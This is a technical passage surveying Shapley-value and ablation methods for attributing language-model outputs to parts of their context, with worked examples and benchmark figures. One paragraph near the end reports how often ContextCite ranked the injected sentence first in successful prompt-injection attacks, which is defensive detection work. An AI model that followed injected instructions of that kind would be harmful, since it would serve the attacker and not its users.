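Each evaluation takes more computation when the model being explained is a generative language model, because the model is larger and its output is a text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, proposed a sampling method that needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it works with a model behind an interface that returns only text. It removes tokens from the prompt, has the model generate a new response, and takes f to be the similarity between the new response and the original one. The similarity is the cosine between two vectors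 of word frequencies that give more weight to rare words. However, generating a response takes one forward pass per output token, while scoring a fixed response takes a single pass. Randomness in the generation, if the user leaves it on, also adds noise.

For a prompt of n tokens, the method runs all n leave-one-out (LOO) inputs and a random sample of other subsets. A token's score is the average similarity over the subsets that contain it minus the average over those that don't. Despite the method's name, this score does not estimate the Shapley value. If all subsets are used, the score is the Banzhaf value. If only the LOO inputs are used, it ranks the tokens exactly as LOO does. With the LOO inputs and only some of the other subsets, the score is a mixture of the two, weighted towards nearly complete prompts.

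The budget is a fraction of all 2^n subsets, so it grows exponentially with n. A sampling ratio of 0.1 means about 100 responses for a prompt of 10 tokens, 105,000 for 20 tokens and 107 million for 30. Using phrases rather than tokens as the sources keeps n small, and would be the only practical choice for a long prompt. The printed algorithm also appears to contain an error. It sets the number of subsets to the minimum of n and the sampling budget, which would rule out random subsets. The accompanying text describes random subsets in addition to the leave-one-out inputs, so "minimum" is probably a slip for "maximum".

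Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared the sampled scores with those from all subsets. Adding random subsets to the LOO inputs improved accuracy only once the ratio reached about 0.4, and smaller additions sometimes introduced noise without much gain in accuracy. They don't report prompt lengths, but for a 20-token prompt, a ratio of 0.4 would mean about 420,000 responses. In another test, they inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for language models. Their method scored the real words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted words. The difference was 0.019 when a Llama 3 model rated the words directly and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 suggests that much of the 0.033 could be due to chance. Horovicz and Goldshmidt acknowledge that scores vary between runs, but give no figure comparable to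 the seed-to-seed correlations for BERT.

### TokenShapley

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a predictor simple enough that Shapley values can be calculated exactly. The method stores each token in the context with an embedding (a vector that represents meaning) of the words just before it. To explain a token in the response, it embeds the query and the response up to that point and finds the stored entries with the most similar embeddings. In the paper's experiments, f(S) is 1 if the nearest entry in S holds the token being explained, and 0 otherwise.

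The Shapley values of this function have a closed form. Suppose three entries, ordered from nearest to farthest, hold the right token, a wrong one and the right one again. The nearest entry gets 5/6 because it makes the prediction correct in every order except the one where it arrives after the third entry and before the second. The second gets −1/6 because it makes a correct prediction wrong only when it arrives after the third and before the first. The third gets 1/3. The scores add up to 1, as they should.

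TokenShapley never runs the language model on an ablated input. It only needs to compute the embeddings, which can happen in advance, and run a search whose computation grows linearly with the number of context tokens. Xiao and colleagues scored only the ten nearest entries for each response token. They say typical contexts are under 512 tokens, although one task, looking up a value in a list of random keys and values, had about 5,000. TokenShapley answered every example of that task correctly, but they point out that a plain text search would too.

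The TokenShapley paper compares its method with ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which fits a linear model to random ablations. One test used 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pages and checked each method's five highest-scored sentences against a human-labelled answer passage. TokenShapley had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.417, while ContextCite scored 0.329 with 8 ablations, 0.405 with 64 and 0.412 with 256. TokenShapley lost its advantage over ContextCite with 64 ablations in a second test, which removed the selected sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the model's response fell. On summaries of news articles, the drop for TokenShapley was 1.01 with Llama 3 and 1.33 with Mistral, compared with 1.38 and 1.48 for ContextCite with 64 ablations and 0.88 and 0.91 with 8.

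This pattern is to be expected, because TokenShapley's Shapley values are exact for the nearest-neighbour predictor but not for the language model. TokenShapley is good at corroborative attribution and less good at contributive attribution. It also relies on exact token matches, so it would miss a passage that the response paraphrases in entirely different words.

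## Fitting richer models to the same evaluations

KernelSHAP's regression has one coefficient per source, so it can't represent an effect that two sources have only in combination, and that effect becomes noise in the scores. A larger sample averages the noise out. With a fixed number of evaluations, one can instead choose ablations so that much of the noise cancels, or replace the linear function with a surrogate model that can represent interactions. Below, d is the number of sources.

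### Pairing each ablation with its complement

Suppose a language model reads a contract and answers that the fee is 680 euros. Sentence A states that the fee is twice the deposit, sentence B that the deposit is 340 euros, and sentence C that similar firms charge between 600 and 700 euros. Let f be the log-probability of the answer, minus its value when all three sentences are missing. In this invented case, C adds 0.6 whatever else is present, while A and B add 1 together and nothing separately:

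| Sentences kept | f | Sentences kept | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | A, B | 1 |
| A | 0 | A, C | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | B, C | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | A, B, C | 1.6 |

The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. If KernelSHAP's sample contains only "A alone" and "B alone", f is 0 for both, so A and B get scores of 0 and C gets the whole 1.6.

Paired sampling adds the complement of each ablation, which keeps exactly the sentences that the ablation removed. The complement of "A alone" is "B and C", where f is 0.6, 1 less than for the full input. This implies a score of 1 for A. Least squares averages this with the earlier estimate of 0 to get 0.5. The other pair does the same for B, and C gets the remaining 0.6. Six evaluations, including the empty and full inputs, give the exact values.

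To see why this works, split the value function into an odd part and an even part. With S^c for the complement of S,

f_odd(S) = (f(S) − f(S^c)) / 2 and f_even(S) = (f(S) + f(S^c)) / 2

In the Shapley formula, f(S) enters the score of any source in S with the weight (|S| − 1)! (d − |S|)! / d!, and f(S^c) enters the same score with the same weight and the opposite sign. The score therefore depends only on the differences f(S) − f(S^c), and the even part contributes nothing to it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that a paired sample splits the regression into two separate fits, one for the even part and one for the odd part. Errors in fitting the even part then can't affect the scores, although they can when the sample is unpaired.

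The joint effect of exactly two sources consists of an additive odd part and an even remainder. A linear fit to paired ablations is therefore exact if no interaction involves more than two sources and the sample has enough distinct pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues credit Mayer and Wüthrich with proving this case in 2025, and extend it to show that, with pairing, a polynomial fit of any odd order k gives the same Shapley values as a fit of order k + 1.

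Interactions among three sources still cause errors. If a document has three passages and the model needs all of them, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Two pairs of ablations, one built from the first passage alone and the other from the second alone, give the three passages scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

In tests with 10,000 evaluations, Fumagalli and colleagues found that unpaired samples gave less accurate estimates on every dataset. They also warn that pairing is not guaranteed to improve accuracy in general. It halves the number of independent observations, and this loss could outweigh the gain if the odd part is complicated.

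### Which set sizes to sample

KernelSHAP samples very small and very large sets most often, and there are so few of them that it often draws the same one again. With 100 sources and 2,000 draws with replacement, about 390 draws would go to the 200 ablations that keep or remove exactly one source, and nearly 30 of those ablations would still never be drawn. The "border trick" runs all 200 once and uses the rest of the budget for sets of other sizes. These 200 include every ablation that removes one source, so the user also gets every leave-one-out (LOO) score without further ablations.

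Leverage-score sampling changes the sampling probabilities for all set sizes. In a least-squares problem, the leverage of an observation measures how much the fit at that point depends on the observation itself. A sample that misses high-leverage observations can produce a very inaccurate fit. In the Shapley regression, a set of size k has a leverage of 1/C(d, k), so sampling by leverage gives every set size the same total probability. With 100 sources, about 20 percent of the sampled sets contain or omit at most ten sources, compared with 59 percent under KernelSHAP's probabilities. The regression then reweights the observations so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

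Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter proposed this estimator, LeverageSHAP, in 2025 and proved a bound on the number of evaluations it needs. With a fixed high probability, on the order of d log d + d/ε evaluations give a fit whose weighted squared error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best additive function. The squared error of the estimated Shapley values is then at most ε times a quantity proportional to the error left by the best additive function. The guarantee is therefore strong when f is nearly additive and weakens as interactions account for more of f. For 100 sources, d log d is about 460 with natural logarithms, but the bound omits a constant factor, so it gives the budget's growth rate but not the number of ablations to run.

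### Regression MSR

A surrogate that is not linear can represent interactions directly, but it has to be a model whose own Shapley values are easy to compute. Decision trees qualify. Each leaf of a tree has a value c, and an ablation reaches the leaf only if it keeps r particular sources and removes l others. The leaf contributes

c · (r − 1)! · l! / (r + l)!

to the Shapley value of each of the r sources, and −c · r! · (l − 1)! / (r + l)! to that of each of the l sources. For the contract, a tree that splits on A and then on B has a leaf with value 1 where both are present. Here r is 2 and l is 0, so A and B get 1/2 each. The Shapley values of a whole ensemble of trees are the sums over all leaves.

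These values are exact for the trees, but the trees are only an approximation of the model. Even with unlimited evaluations, a tree ensemble of limited size may keep some error. Regression MSR, which Witter, Yurong Liu and Musco proposed in 2025, corrects for this in three steps:

1. Run the model on the sampled ablations, fit a tree ensemble g to the results and compute the Shapley values of g.
2. For each ablation already run, compute the residual f(S) − g(S).
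3. Estimate the Shapley values of the residual from the same ablations, and add them to those of g.

Step 3 uses maximum sample reuse (MSR), in which every evaluation contributes to every score. The estimate for source i is the average of ±w · f(S)/P(S) over the sample, where w is the Shapley weight, P(S) is the probability of drawing S, and the sign is positive if S contains i. Used alone, this estimator is noisy because its variance grows with the square of f. For example, adding 10 to f would leave the true scores unchanged but greatly increase the noise. After a good tree fit, however, the noise is small because the residuals are small.

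Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on eight value functions, using 30 predictions for each and budgets from d + 1 to 20,000 evaluations. The only text task used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to classify the sentiment of 14-token film-review excerpts. The results below are mean squared errors in units of 0.00001. They are for about 100 evaluations per source, except for the factorial design, described further down, which has its own fixed budget.

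| Estimator | Text, 14 tokens | Image, 16 patches | Cancer data, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR alone | 75 | 12 | 2,200 | 4,700 |
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 |
| Cubic polynomial | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | not run |
| Trees alone | 36 | 4.6 | 42 | 70 |
| Regression MSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
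| Factorial design | 160 | 53 | 0.064 | not run |

On the text, the residual correction reduced the error of the trees to about a twelfth. LeverageSHAP with pairing, which uses no trees, had an eighth of the squared error of permutation sampling. Regression MSR made a smaller further improvement, reducing the squared error by another factor of 2.5. The typical error per token was about 0.025 for permutation sampling, 0.009 for LeverageSHAP and 0.006 for Regression MSR.

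The text game is small because the benchmark needs exact values for comparison, and 14 tokens have only 16,384 subsets. The budget of 1,440 evaluations is already 9 percent of them. For larger inputs, exact values are available only when the explained model has a special structure, so the benchmark's larger games all use boosted trees that Fumagalli and colleagues trained on tabular data. A tree surrogate has an obvious advantage in explaining a tree, so it is unclear whether the much larger gains on some of these games would carry over to a language model with 100 sentences in its input.

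### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, combines pairing with a surrogate that contains only the interactions relevant to Shapley values. It uses the Fourier expansion of the value function,

f(S) = Σ_T β_T · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

where T runs over all groups of sources. Each term has a fixed size and changes sign whenever one member of its group enters or leaves the input. In the contract example, the coefficients are 0.55 for the empty group, −0.25 for A, −0.25 for B, −0.3 for C and 0.25 for the group of A and B. The other three are 0.

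A term belongs to the odd part of f if its group has an odd number of members. The Shapley values need only those terms:

Shapley_i = −2 Σ β_T / |T|, over groups T of odd size that contain i

This gives 0.5 for A and 0.6 for C, as before. The interaction between A and B belongs to the even part, so it doesn't affect these values.

The algorithm draws paired ablations and fits boosted trees to the results, by default 100 trees with a depth of up to 10. It uses the trees only to select the odd-sized groups of sources with the largest Fourier coefficients. A weighted regression on the original evaluations then estimates the coefficients, with one term for each source and one for each selected group. By default the regression has one term for every ten evaluations. With 1,440 evaluations and 14 tokens, it has 144 terms, 14 for the tokens and 130 for groups. As the budget approaches all 2^d subsets,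 the estimates converge to the true Shapley values, so no residual correction is necessary.

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight value functions, but on the text it came second to Regression MSR. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 regression terms, its error was at most a sixth of LeverageSHAP's on every task, including the text. But that budget covers more than half of the 16,384 subsets, so the result is weak evidence about longer inputs. Allowing one term for every two evaluations led to overfitting.

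Apart from the model evaluations, most of the computation is in the regression. The number of terms grows with the budget m, so the regression time grows as m³, and doubling the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 makes the regression take about eight times as long. Fumagalli and colleagues ran the estimators on a laptop and added a simulated delay for each evaluation. Even with a delay of only one millisecond, OddSHAP was still the most accurate for a given total time.

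### ProxySHAP

The scores so far describe single sources. A user may also want to know which sources act together. The interaction of sources i and j in the presence of a set S is

f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

and the Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this quantity over all S. For sentences A and B of the contract it is 1, while for A and C it is 0.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends Regression MSR to interaction indices. Its method, ProxySHAP, fits boosted trees, computes their interactions exactly and optionally adds an MSR estimate for the residual. ProxySHAP uses a closed formula for each leaf, so it can compute each interaction in a single pass over the trees. ProxySPEX computes Fourier coefficients first, which can take a number of steps that grows as 4 to the power of the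 tree depth.

The residual correction is less dependable for interactions than for single sources. With sampling that treats all set sizes equally, the bound on its variance grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of sources, for single-source effects, but with d^(k−1) for interactions of k sources. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 sources or when the number of evaluations is far above d^(k−1). With 100 sentences, that threshold is 100 evaluations for pairs and 10,000 for triples.

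They tested the method on 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 features and report errors often several orders of magnitude below those of the baselines. One dataset, again the 14-token film reviews, is pure text. Another experiment explained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 60 to 72 input features, of which roughly 10 to 30 were words. With budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 evaluations, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than the existing linear method in about the same time. With the correction, the calculation took about ten times as long and the explanations were no better.

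Accuracy also depends on the settings of the trees. Thies and colleagues searched 200 configurations per game, each with five-fold cross-validation, and found that many shallow trees, typically 2,000, worked best for games with many sources. At small and medium budgets, a preset of 2,000 trees of depth 3 was about as accurate as the full search and saves most of the tuning time.

### Choosing the next ablation with a Gaussian process

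All these methods fix the sampling scheme in advance. ShaplEIG, by Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), chooses each ablation based on earlier results. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts f for every ablation not yet run, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Two ablations count as similar if they keep mostly the same sources. Each source on which they differ multiplies their covariance by a factor below 1, learned from the data. A factor close to 1 means that the source has little effect on f.

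Shapley values are linear in f, so the Gaussian process also gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each one in closed form. After some initial evaluations, ShaplEIG repeatedly calculates how much information about the Shapley values each of many candidate ablations would provide on average, runs the model on the most informative one, and refits the process. Once it has run every ablation, its estimates equal the true values.

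Rundel and colleagues report better accuracy than existing estimators when few evaluations are allowed, in games with 8 to 101 players. They highlight tasks where each evaluation takes a lot of computation, such as retraining a model on part of its data, and tasks that involve explaining vision models. The calculation between evaluations is slow because each refit involves matrix operations whose time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations. The whole estimation can take hours or days.

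ShapleyOG, by Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), removes much of this delay by running ablations in pairs and modelling only the odd part of f. They prove that, for fixed settings of the process, this gives the same Shapley estimates and uncertainties from half as many observations, so a step whose time grows with the cube of the number of observations takes an eighth as long. The method also refits the process only occasionally and uses a faster numerical integration, which reduces the scaling of another step from d⁴ to d². Together, these changes made the calculation up to 1,634 times faster.

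With this speed-up, adaptive selection had a lower average error than LeverageSHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP at equal total time, provided each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. A large language model can easily take that long to read a long document. However, the average covers a varied benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the method works on text. Adaptive selection also has to wait for each result before it chooses the next pair, so a graphics processor that could handle dozens of ablations in one batch would lose much of its speed. For text, this could matter more than the time spent on the fit.

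### What a linear fit misses

For Shapley values alone, a paired linear fit was exact in the contract example. But as a prediction of what the model does, the linear function is still wrong. The best one over all eight ablations is

−0.25 + 0.5 · A + 0.5 · B + 0.6 · C

with each letter equal to 1 if the sentence is present and 0 otherwise. It explains 77.5 percent of the variance of f, and no number of further evaluations would raise that. It also ranks C as the most influential sentence. In fact, removing C lowers f by 0.6, while removing A or B lowers it by 1.

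A surrogate with a term for A and B together avoids this mistake. The Möbius expansion expresses f as a sum over groups of sources, where each group adds its coefficient only if all its members are present. For the contract, it has two terms, with coefficients of 1 for the group of A and B and 0.6 for C. A boosted tree ensemble can also represent f exactly, and if fitted to enough of the eight ablations, it would correctly predict the effect of each removal.

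Listing all possible groups is impractical for long inputs. An input of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) search for the few groups that matter without listing the others.

### SPEX

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients in the Fourier expansion of f are large, and that these belong to small groups. Although the Möbius expansion is often sparser, Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier expansion because recovering Möbius coefficients amplifies noise in the evaluations.

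The method first draws eight random groups of sources. It then switches the groups on or off in every combination, which gives 2^8 = 256 ablations. A source in several groups switches each time one of them does. A Fourier transform of the 256 results gives 256 sums, and each coefficient of f falls into exactly one of them. If only a few coefficients are large, many sums contain a single large coefficient.

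To find out which interaction each sum contains, SPEX repeats the 256 ablations with a chosen set of sources flipped, removing those it had kept and restoring those it had removed. A sum that contains one large coefficient changes sign if its interaction includes an odd number of the flipped sources. Flipping A alone would therefore show whether A belongs to the interaction. Testing the sources one by one would take d repetitions, so SPEX takes its sets from a BCH code, a type of code that corrects errors in transmitted messages. About t · log₂ d repetitions are then enough to identify interactions of up to t sources, even if noise corrupts some of the signs.

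SPEX uses three independent sets of random groups. When it identifies a coefficient in one set, it subtracts the estimate from the sums that contain that coefficient in the other two. If this leaves only one coefficient in a sum, SPEX can identify that coefficient too.

In the experiments t was 5, so the total was about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ d evaluations, or 3,840 · log₂ d. This is roughly 25,500 for 100 sources and 38,000 for 1,000. Doubling the number of sources adds only 3,840 evaluations, as long as the number of important interactions stays the same. If a longer document has more important interactions, more of them share the same 256 sums, and the method needs more groups. The user can run all the ablations in parallel, since the choice of which sources to ablate never depends on an earlier result.

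Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three text tasks. In the first, DistilBERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews, with words as sources. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions. Those from HotpotQA require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and they used sentences as sources. Those from DROP require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, and they used words. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in f that the surrogate explains, on 10,000 random ablations per input. For long inputs, SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to about 20 percent. In the phrase "never fails to impress", it identified the double negative as an interaction, while methods that score single words assigned positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately.

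Like the linear datamodeling score (LDS), R² on random ablations favours surrogates fitted to inputs with about half their sources missing. Butler and colleagues cite results in which SHAP scores have an R² below 0, worse than always predicting the average. SHAP scores that predict poorly when half the sources are missing may still be good estimates of Shapley values.

### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three sources has a large coefficient, for example, the pairs within it usually do too. They checked this on 20 inputs from sentiment analysis and image captioning, running SPEX until it explained over 90 percent of the variance. For each of the largest coefficients, they calculated what share of the groups formed by removing one source were also among the largest. The average share was consistently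 above 80 percent.

Boosted trees suit such functions because they grow one split at a time. After a split on A has reduced the error, the next split can capture an effect of B that occurs only when A is present. ProxySPEX fits trees to uniformly random ablations, extracts their Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. ProxySPEX then refits the selected coefficients to the original evaluations if cross-validation shows an improvement.

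The budgets in the experiments were α · d · log₂ d evaluations, with α between 2 and 8. For the text tasks, this comes to the following numbers:

| Task | Sources | Evaluations at α = 2 | Evaluations at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 256 to 512 words | 4,096 to 9,216 | 16,384 to 36,864 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 64 to 128 sentences | 768 to 1,792 | 3,072 to 7,168 |
| DROP, Llama-3-8B | 256 to 512 words | 4,096 to 9,216 | 16,384 to 36,864 |

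The main baseline was LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. On average across these three tasks and one with images and captions, ProxySPEX explained the model's output about 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO. The gap widened with more evaluations because LASSO's accuracy levelled off, as in the contract example. SPEX needed about ten times as many evaluations as ProxySPEX to reach the same accuracy, and was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of evaluations.

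Butler and colleagues also removed the sources that each surrogate predicted would have the largest joint effect. When the surrogate includes interactions, finding the best set to remove requires a search, which they did by integer programming in negligible time. At α = 8, removing the sources that ProxySPEX selected changed the model's output substantially more than removing those that LASSO selected. Since this test removes only a few sources from an otherwise complete input, it is better evidence than R² that the interactions help identify what the response depends on.

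Fitting ProxySPEX's trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding for the same number of ablations. But at equal accuracy, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX overall on the film reviews, where the model is small, and about five times as fast on the larger image-caption model.

The hierarchy assumption can fail, for example on an idealised double negative where f is 1 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both absent, and −1 if only one is present. Neither word changes f on average, so a first split on either one doesn't reduce the error, and the trees find the interaction only by chance. SPEX doesn't have this problem, because the function has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient. The Shapley values of both words are 0 because the function is even, so even a perfect Shapley estimate would not show that the words matter.

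### Where a simpler method does better

A few hundred evaluations of a long document are too few to fit most of these richer models. OddSHAP adds interactions only above ten evaluations per source, which is 980 for a document of 98 sentences. Below that, it returns the trees' Shapley values uncorrected. Fumagalli and colleagues describe this fallback as comparable to LeverageSHAP or Regression MSR at small budgets, but trees alone had nearly five times the error of LeverageSHAP on the 14-token text at 1,440 evaluations. The smallest ProxySPEX budget for 98 sentences would be about 1,300, while the published comparisons between TokenShapley and ContextCite used 8 to 256 ablations. For budgets of that size, a linear fit with paired ablations seems safer, although none of these studies tested long texts with so few evaluations.

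Methods that assume few interactions have trouble when interactions are dense. The factorial design in the error table, a fixed scheme of ablations by Zhou and colleagues, assumes that groups of five or more sources have no effect. It was the most accurate method on the cancer data, where the explained model was a tree ensemble, but was less accurate than permutation sampling on the text and the images. Fumagalli and colleagues traced this to the Fourier coefficients. Those for groups of five or more sources made up a considerable share of the total in DistilBERT and the vision model, but almost none of it in the tree ensembles. FourierSHAP, which fits a sparse Fourier expansion and computes the Shapley values from it, had about 30 times the error of permutation sampling on the text. Adding all interactions of up to three tokens to the regression did not reduce the error on the text either,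 as the cubic polynomial row shows.

These results are consistent with the success of ProxySPEX, because a surrogate with 200 terms may predict the response to random ablations well and still leave out many small interactions that add up to a noticeable error in the Shapley values. They suggest keeping a step that corrects for what the surrogate omits whenever the goal is to estimate Shapley values.

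If the model is fast, the time spent on the fit could be used for more evaluations instead. A 20-second fit takes as long as 200 evaluations at a tenth of a second each, or 20,000 at one millisecond each. The 14-token reviews have only 16,384 subsets each, so at one millisecond per evaluation a user could run every ablation for a review in about 16 seconds and get the exact values.

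## Leave-one-out and sparse linear surrogates

A user can run every ablation of a 14-token review, but not of a 100-sentence document. Leave-one-out (LOO) scoring needs only 101 evaluations for such a document. It is narrower in scope but exact, measuring how much removing one sentence lowers the probability of the response.

### Exact LOO scores

When f is the log-probability of the original response, a LOO score of 0.69 means that removing the source sentence halves the response's probability. Each evaluation gives a log-probability for every response token, so the d + 1 evaluations needed for d sources can also give LOO scores for any single sentence of the response.

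LOO has no sampling error, so a second run gives the same scores apart from rounding. But deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about John, then one about Charlie, then one that begins with "He". If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "He" refers to John.

Duplicated evidence is a bigger problem because every copy scores near 0, as the three redundant passages did earlier. The scores look the same when the model's answer comes from training rather than from the context. One more evaluation, with all the sources removed, can usually separate the two cases, because the response becomes improbable only if it depended on the context.

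### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite, the 2024 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, replaces single removals with random ones:

1. Draw m ablations, each of which keeps every source with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Run the model once on each ablated input and compute the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear function of the ablation vectors to the logits with LASSO.
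5. Use the weight of each source as its score.

LASSO chooses an intercept b and weights w_i that minimise

(1/2m) Σ_j [logit_j − b − Σ_i w_i v_i^(j)]² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

where v_i^(j) is 1 if ablation j keeps source i and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises every nonzero weight, so the fit sets most small weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 throughout.

Using the logit instead of the log-probability makes little difference except for short, confident answers. A statement of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.04, which gives a logit of −3.12 and a log-probability of −3.16.

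In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B describes the January weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence Wikipedia article. With 32 ablations, ContextCite gave scores of 58.1 and 33.9 to two sentences about temperatures, and 3.06 to the next. The logits of the ablated inputs formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences. Removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects.

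### Why 32 ablations can be enough for 100 sentences

In a hypothetical document of 100 sentences, sentences A, B and C raise the logit by 6, 4 and 2, and the other 97 have no effect. Ordinary least squares has 101 unknowns, so it can fit 32 ablations perfectly in infinitely many ways. LASSO penalizes total absolute weight, which here very likely leads to the right fit.

Comparing the average logit with and without each sentence shows why. For A, the expected gap is 6, with a standard error of 0.8 because B and C are also sometimes removed. For an irrelevant sentence, the expected gap is 0, with a standard error of 1.3, but the largest gap among 97 irrelevant sentences will typically be about 3.6. At this stage A stands out, B barely does, and C can't be distinguished from the irrelevant sentences.

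Subtracting A's effect from every logit reduces the largest chance gap to about 2, well below B's 4. Subtracting B's effect too reduces it to about 1, which makes C's gap of 2 visible. LASSO fits all the weights at once rather than in stages, but it works for the same reason. A, B and C together explain all the results, and another small group could do so only by an unlikely coincidence.

The same calculation gives a rule of thumb. If s sentences each have an effect of size w, the gap of an irrelevant sentence has a standard error of w√(s/m). The largest of about d such gaps is roughly w√(2s ln d / m), which is smaller than w when

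m > 2 s ln d

The rule above gives 28 ablations for 3 influential sentences out of 100, and 41 for 3 out of 1,000. The increase is small because the extra sentences have no effects of their own and only add chances for a coincidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify their small budgets with a known theorem of the same form, in which the number of ablations grows in proportion to s log d. The theorem leaves out the constant, and the 2 in the rule comes from a simplified calculation, so neither guarantees that a particular budget is enough.

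### When the sparsity argument fails

The number of ablations grows in proportion to s, the number of sentences that matter. If 11 of 100 sentences matter, the rule of thumb is 101 evaluations. Leave-one-out (LOO) gives exact scores with the same number of evaluations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how many sources matter by removing them one at a time from inputs to Llama-3-8B. They counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least 2. For 95 percent of statements, at most 11 sources were relevant when the model summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, and at most 6 when it answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with Wikipedia articles. This supports the assumption that only a few sources matter, but leave-one-out misses duplicated evidence.

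The argument also assumes that effects are additive. Suppose six sentences each contain the answer, so the response collapses only when all six are gone. A random ablation removes all six with probability 1/64, so there is a 60 percent chance that none of 32 ablations removes them all. In that case the sample contains no evidence that the sentences matter. Even with unlimited ablations, the surrogate would assign each sentence only 1/32 of the full effect. LOO gives all six a score of 0.

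If the response instead requires all six sentences, only 1 ablation in 64 keeps them all, so ContextCite again has a 60 percent chance of detecting no effect. But LOO identifies all six, because removing any one of them from the full input destroys the response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking individual explanations by holding out a few ablations and measuring the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on them. This would detect many poor fits, but it would not reliably catch either problem with the six sentences, because the held-out ablations are just as unlikely to include the informative case.

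### Results with 32 to 256 ablations

The main experiments attributed single sentences from responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA, and the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The baselines were LOO, average attention weights, the size of the gradient for each source, and the similarity between source and statement embeddings.

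With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline on the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5, and on the linear datamodeling score (LDS). At k = 1, it can at best tie with leave-one-out. Using 64, 128 or 256 ablations could improve both measures further, though the results are in bar charts without exact values. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Smaller tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

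Whether 32 ablations take less computation than LOO depends on the length of the context:

| Dataset | Average sentences | LOO evaluations | Longest context, in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 32.4 | about 33 | 172 |
| HotpotQA | 42.0 | 43 | 94 |
| Natural Questions | 103.3 | about 104 | 353 |
| TyDi QA | 165.8 | about 167 | 872 |

For an average news article, ContextCite with 32 ablations takes as many evaluations as LOO, but roughly half the FLOPs because its inputs are about half as long. With 256 ablations, it takes nearly eight times as many evaluations as LOO and about four times the FLOPs. On short contexts, the reason to use ContextCite is therefore that it measures something different from LOO. It saves a lot of compute only on articles as long as those in TyDi QA.

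Extra ablations stop improving the top of the ranking once the few influential sentences are clearly separated from the rest. In the TokenShapley comparison, ContextCite's F1 score barely rose between 64 and 256 ablations. Predicting the effect of arbitrary ablations takes more data, and the surrogate's linear form limits how accurate those predictions can be. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the surrogate's error on held-out ablations and found that LASSO reached a given accuracy with fewer ablations than ordinary least squares. On the news summaries, the average error was still several logits with 512 ablations.

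When a prompt injection succeeds, the cause of the output is known, so the injected sentence should have the highest attribution score. ContextCite ranked it first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, in 90 percent of 20 handcrafted attacks on Phi-3-mini, and in 85 percent of 22 attacks that used optimised strings of characters. In one of the failures, it attributed a refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack, so the attribution may well have been right.

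### Words instead of sentences

Splitting 100 sentences into 2,000 words raises ln d only from 4.6 to 7.6, but it can raise s much more. If 3 words matter, the rule of thumb gives about 46 ablations. If the three influential sentences contain 30 words that matter, it gives about 456. LOO would take 2,001 evaluations either way.

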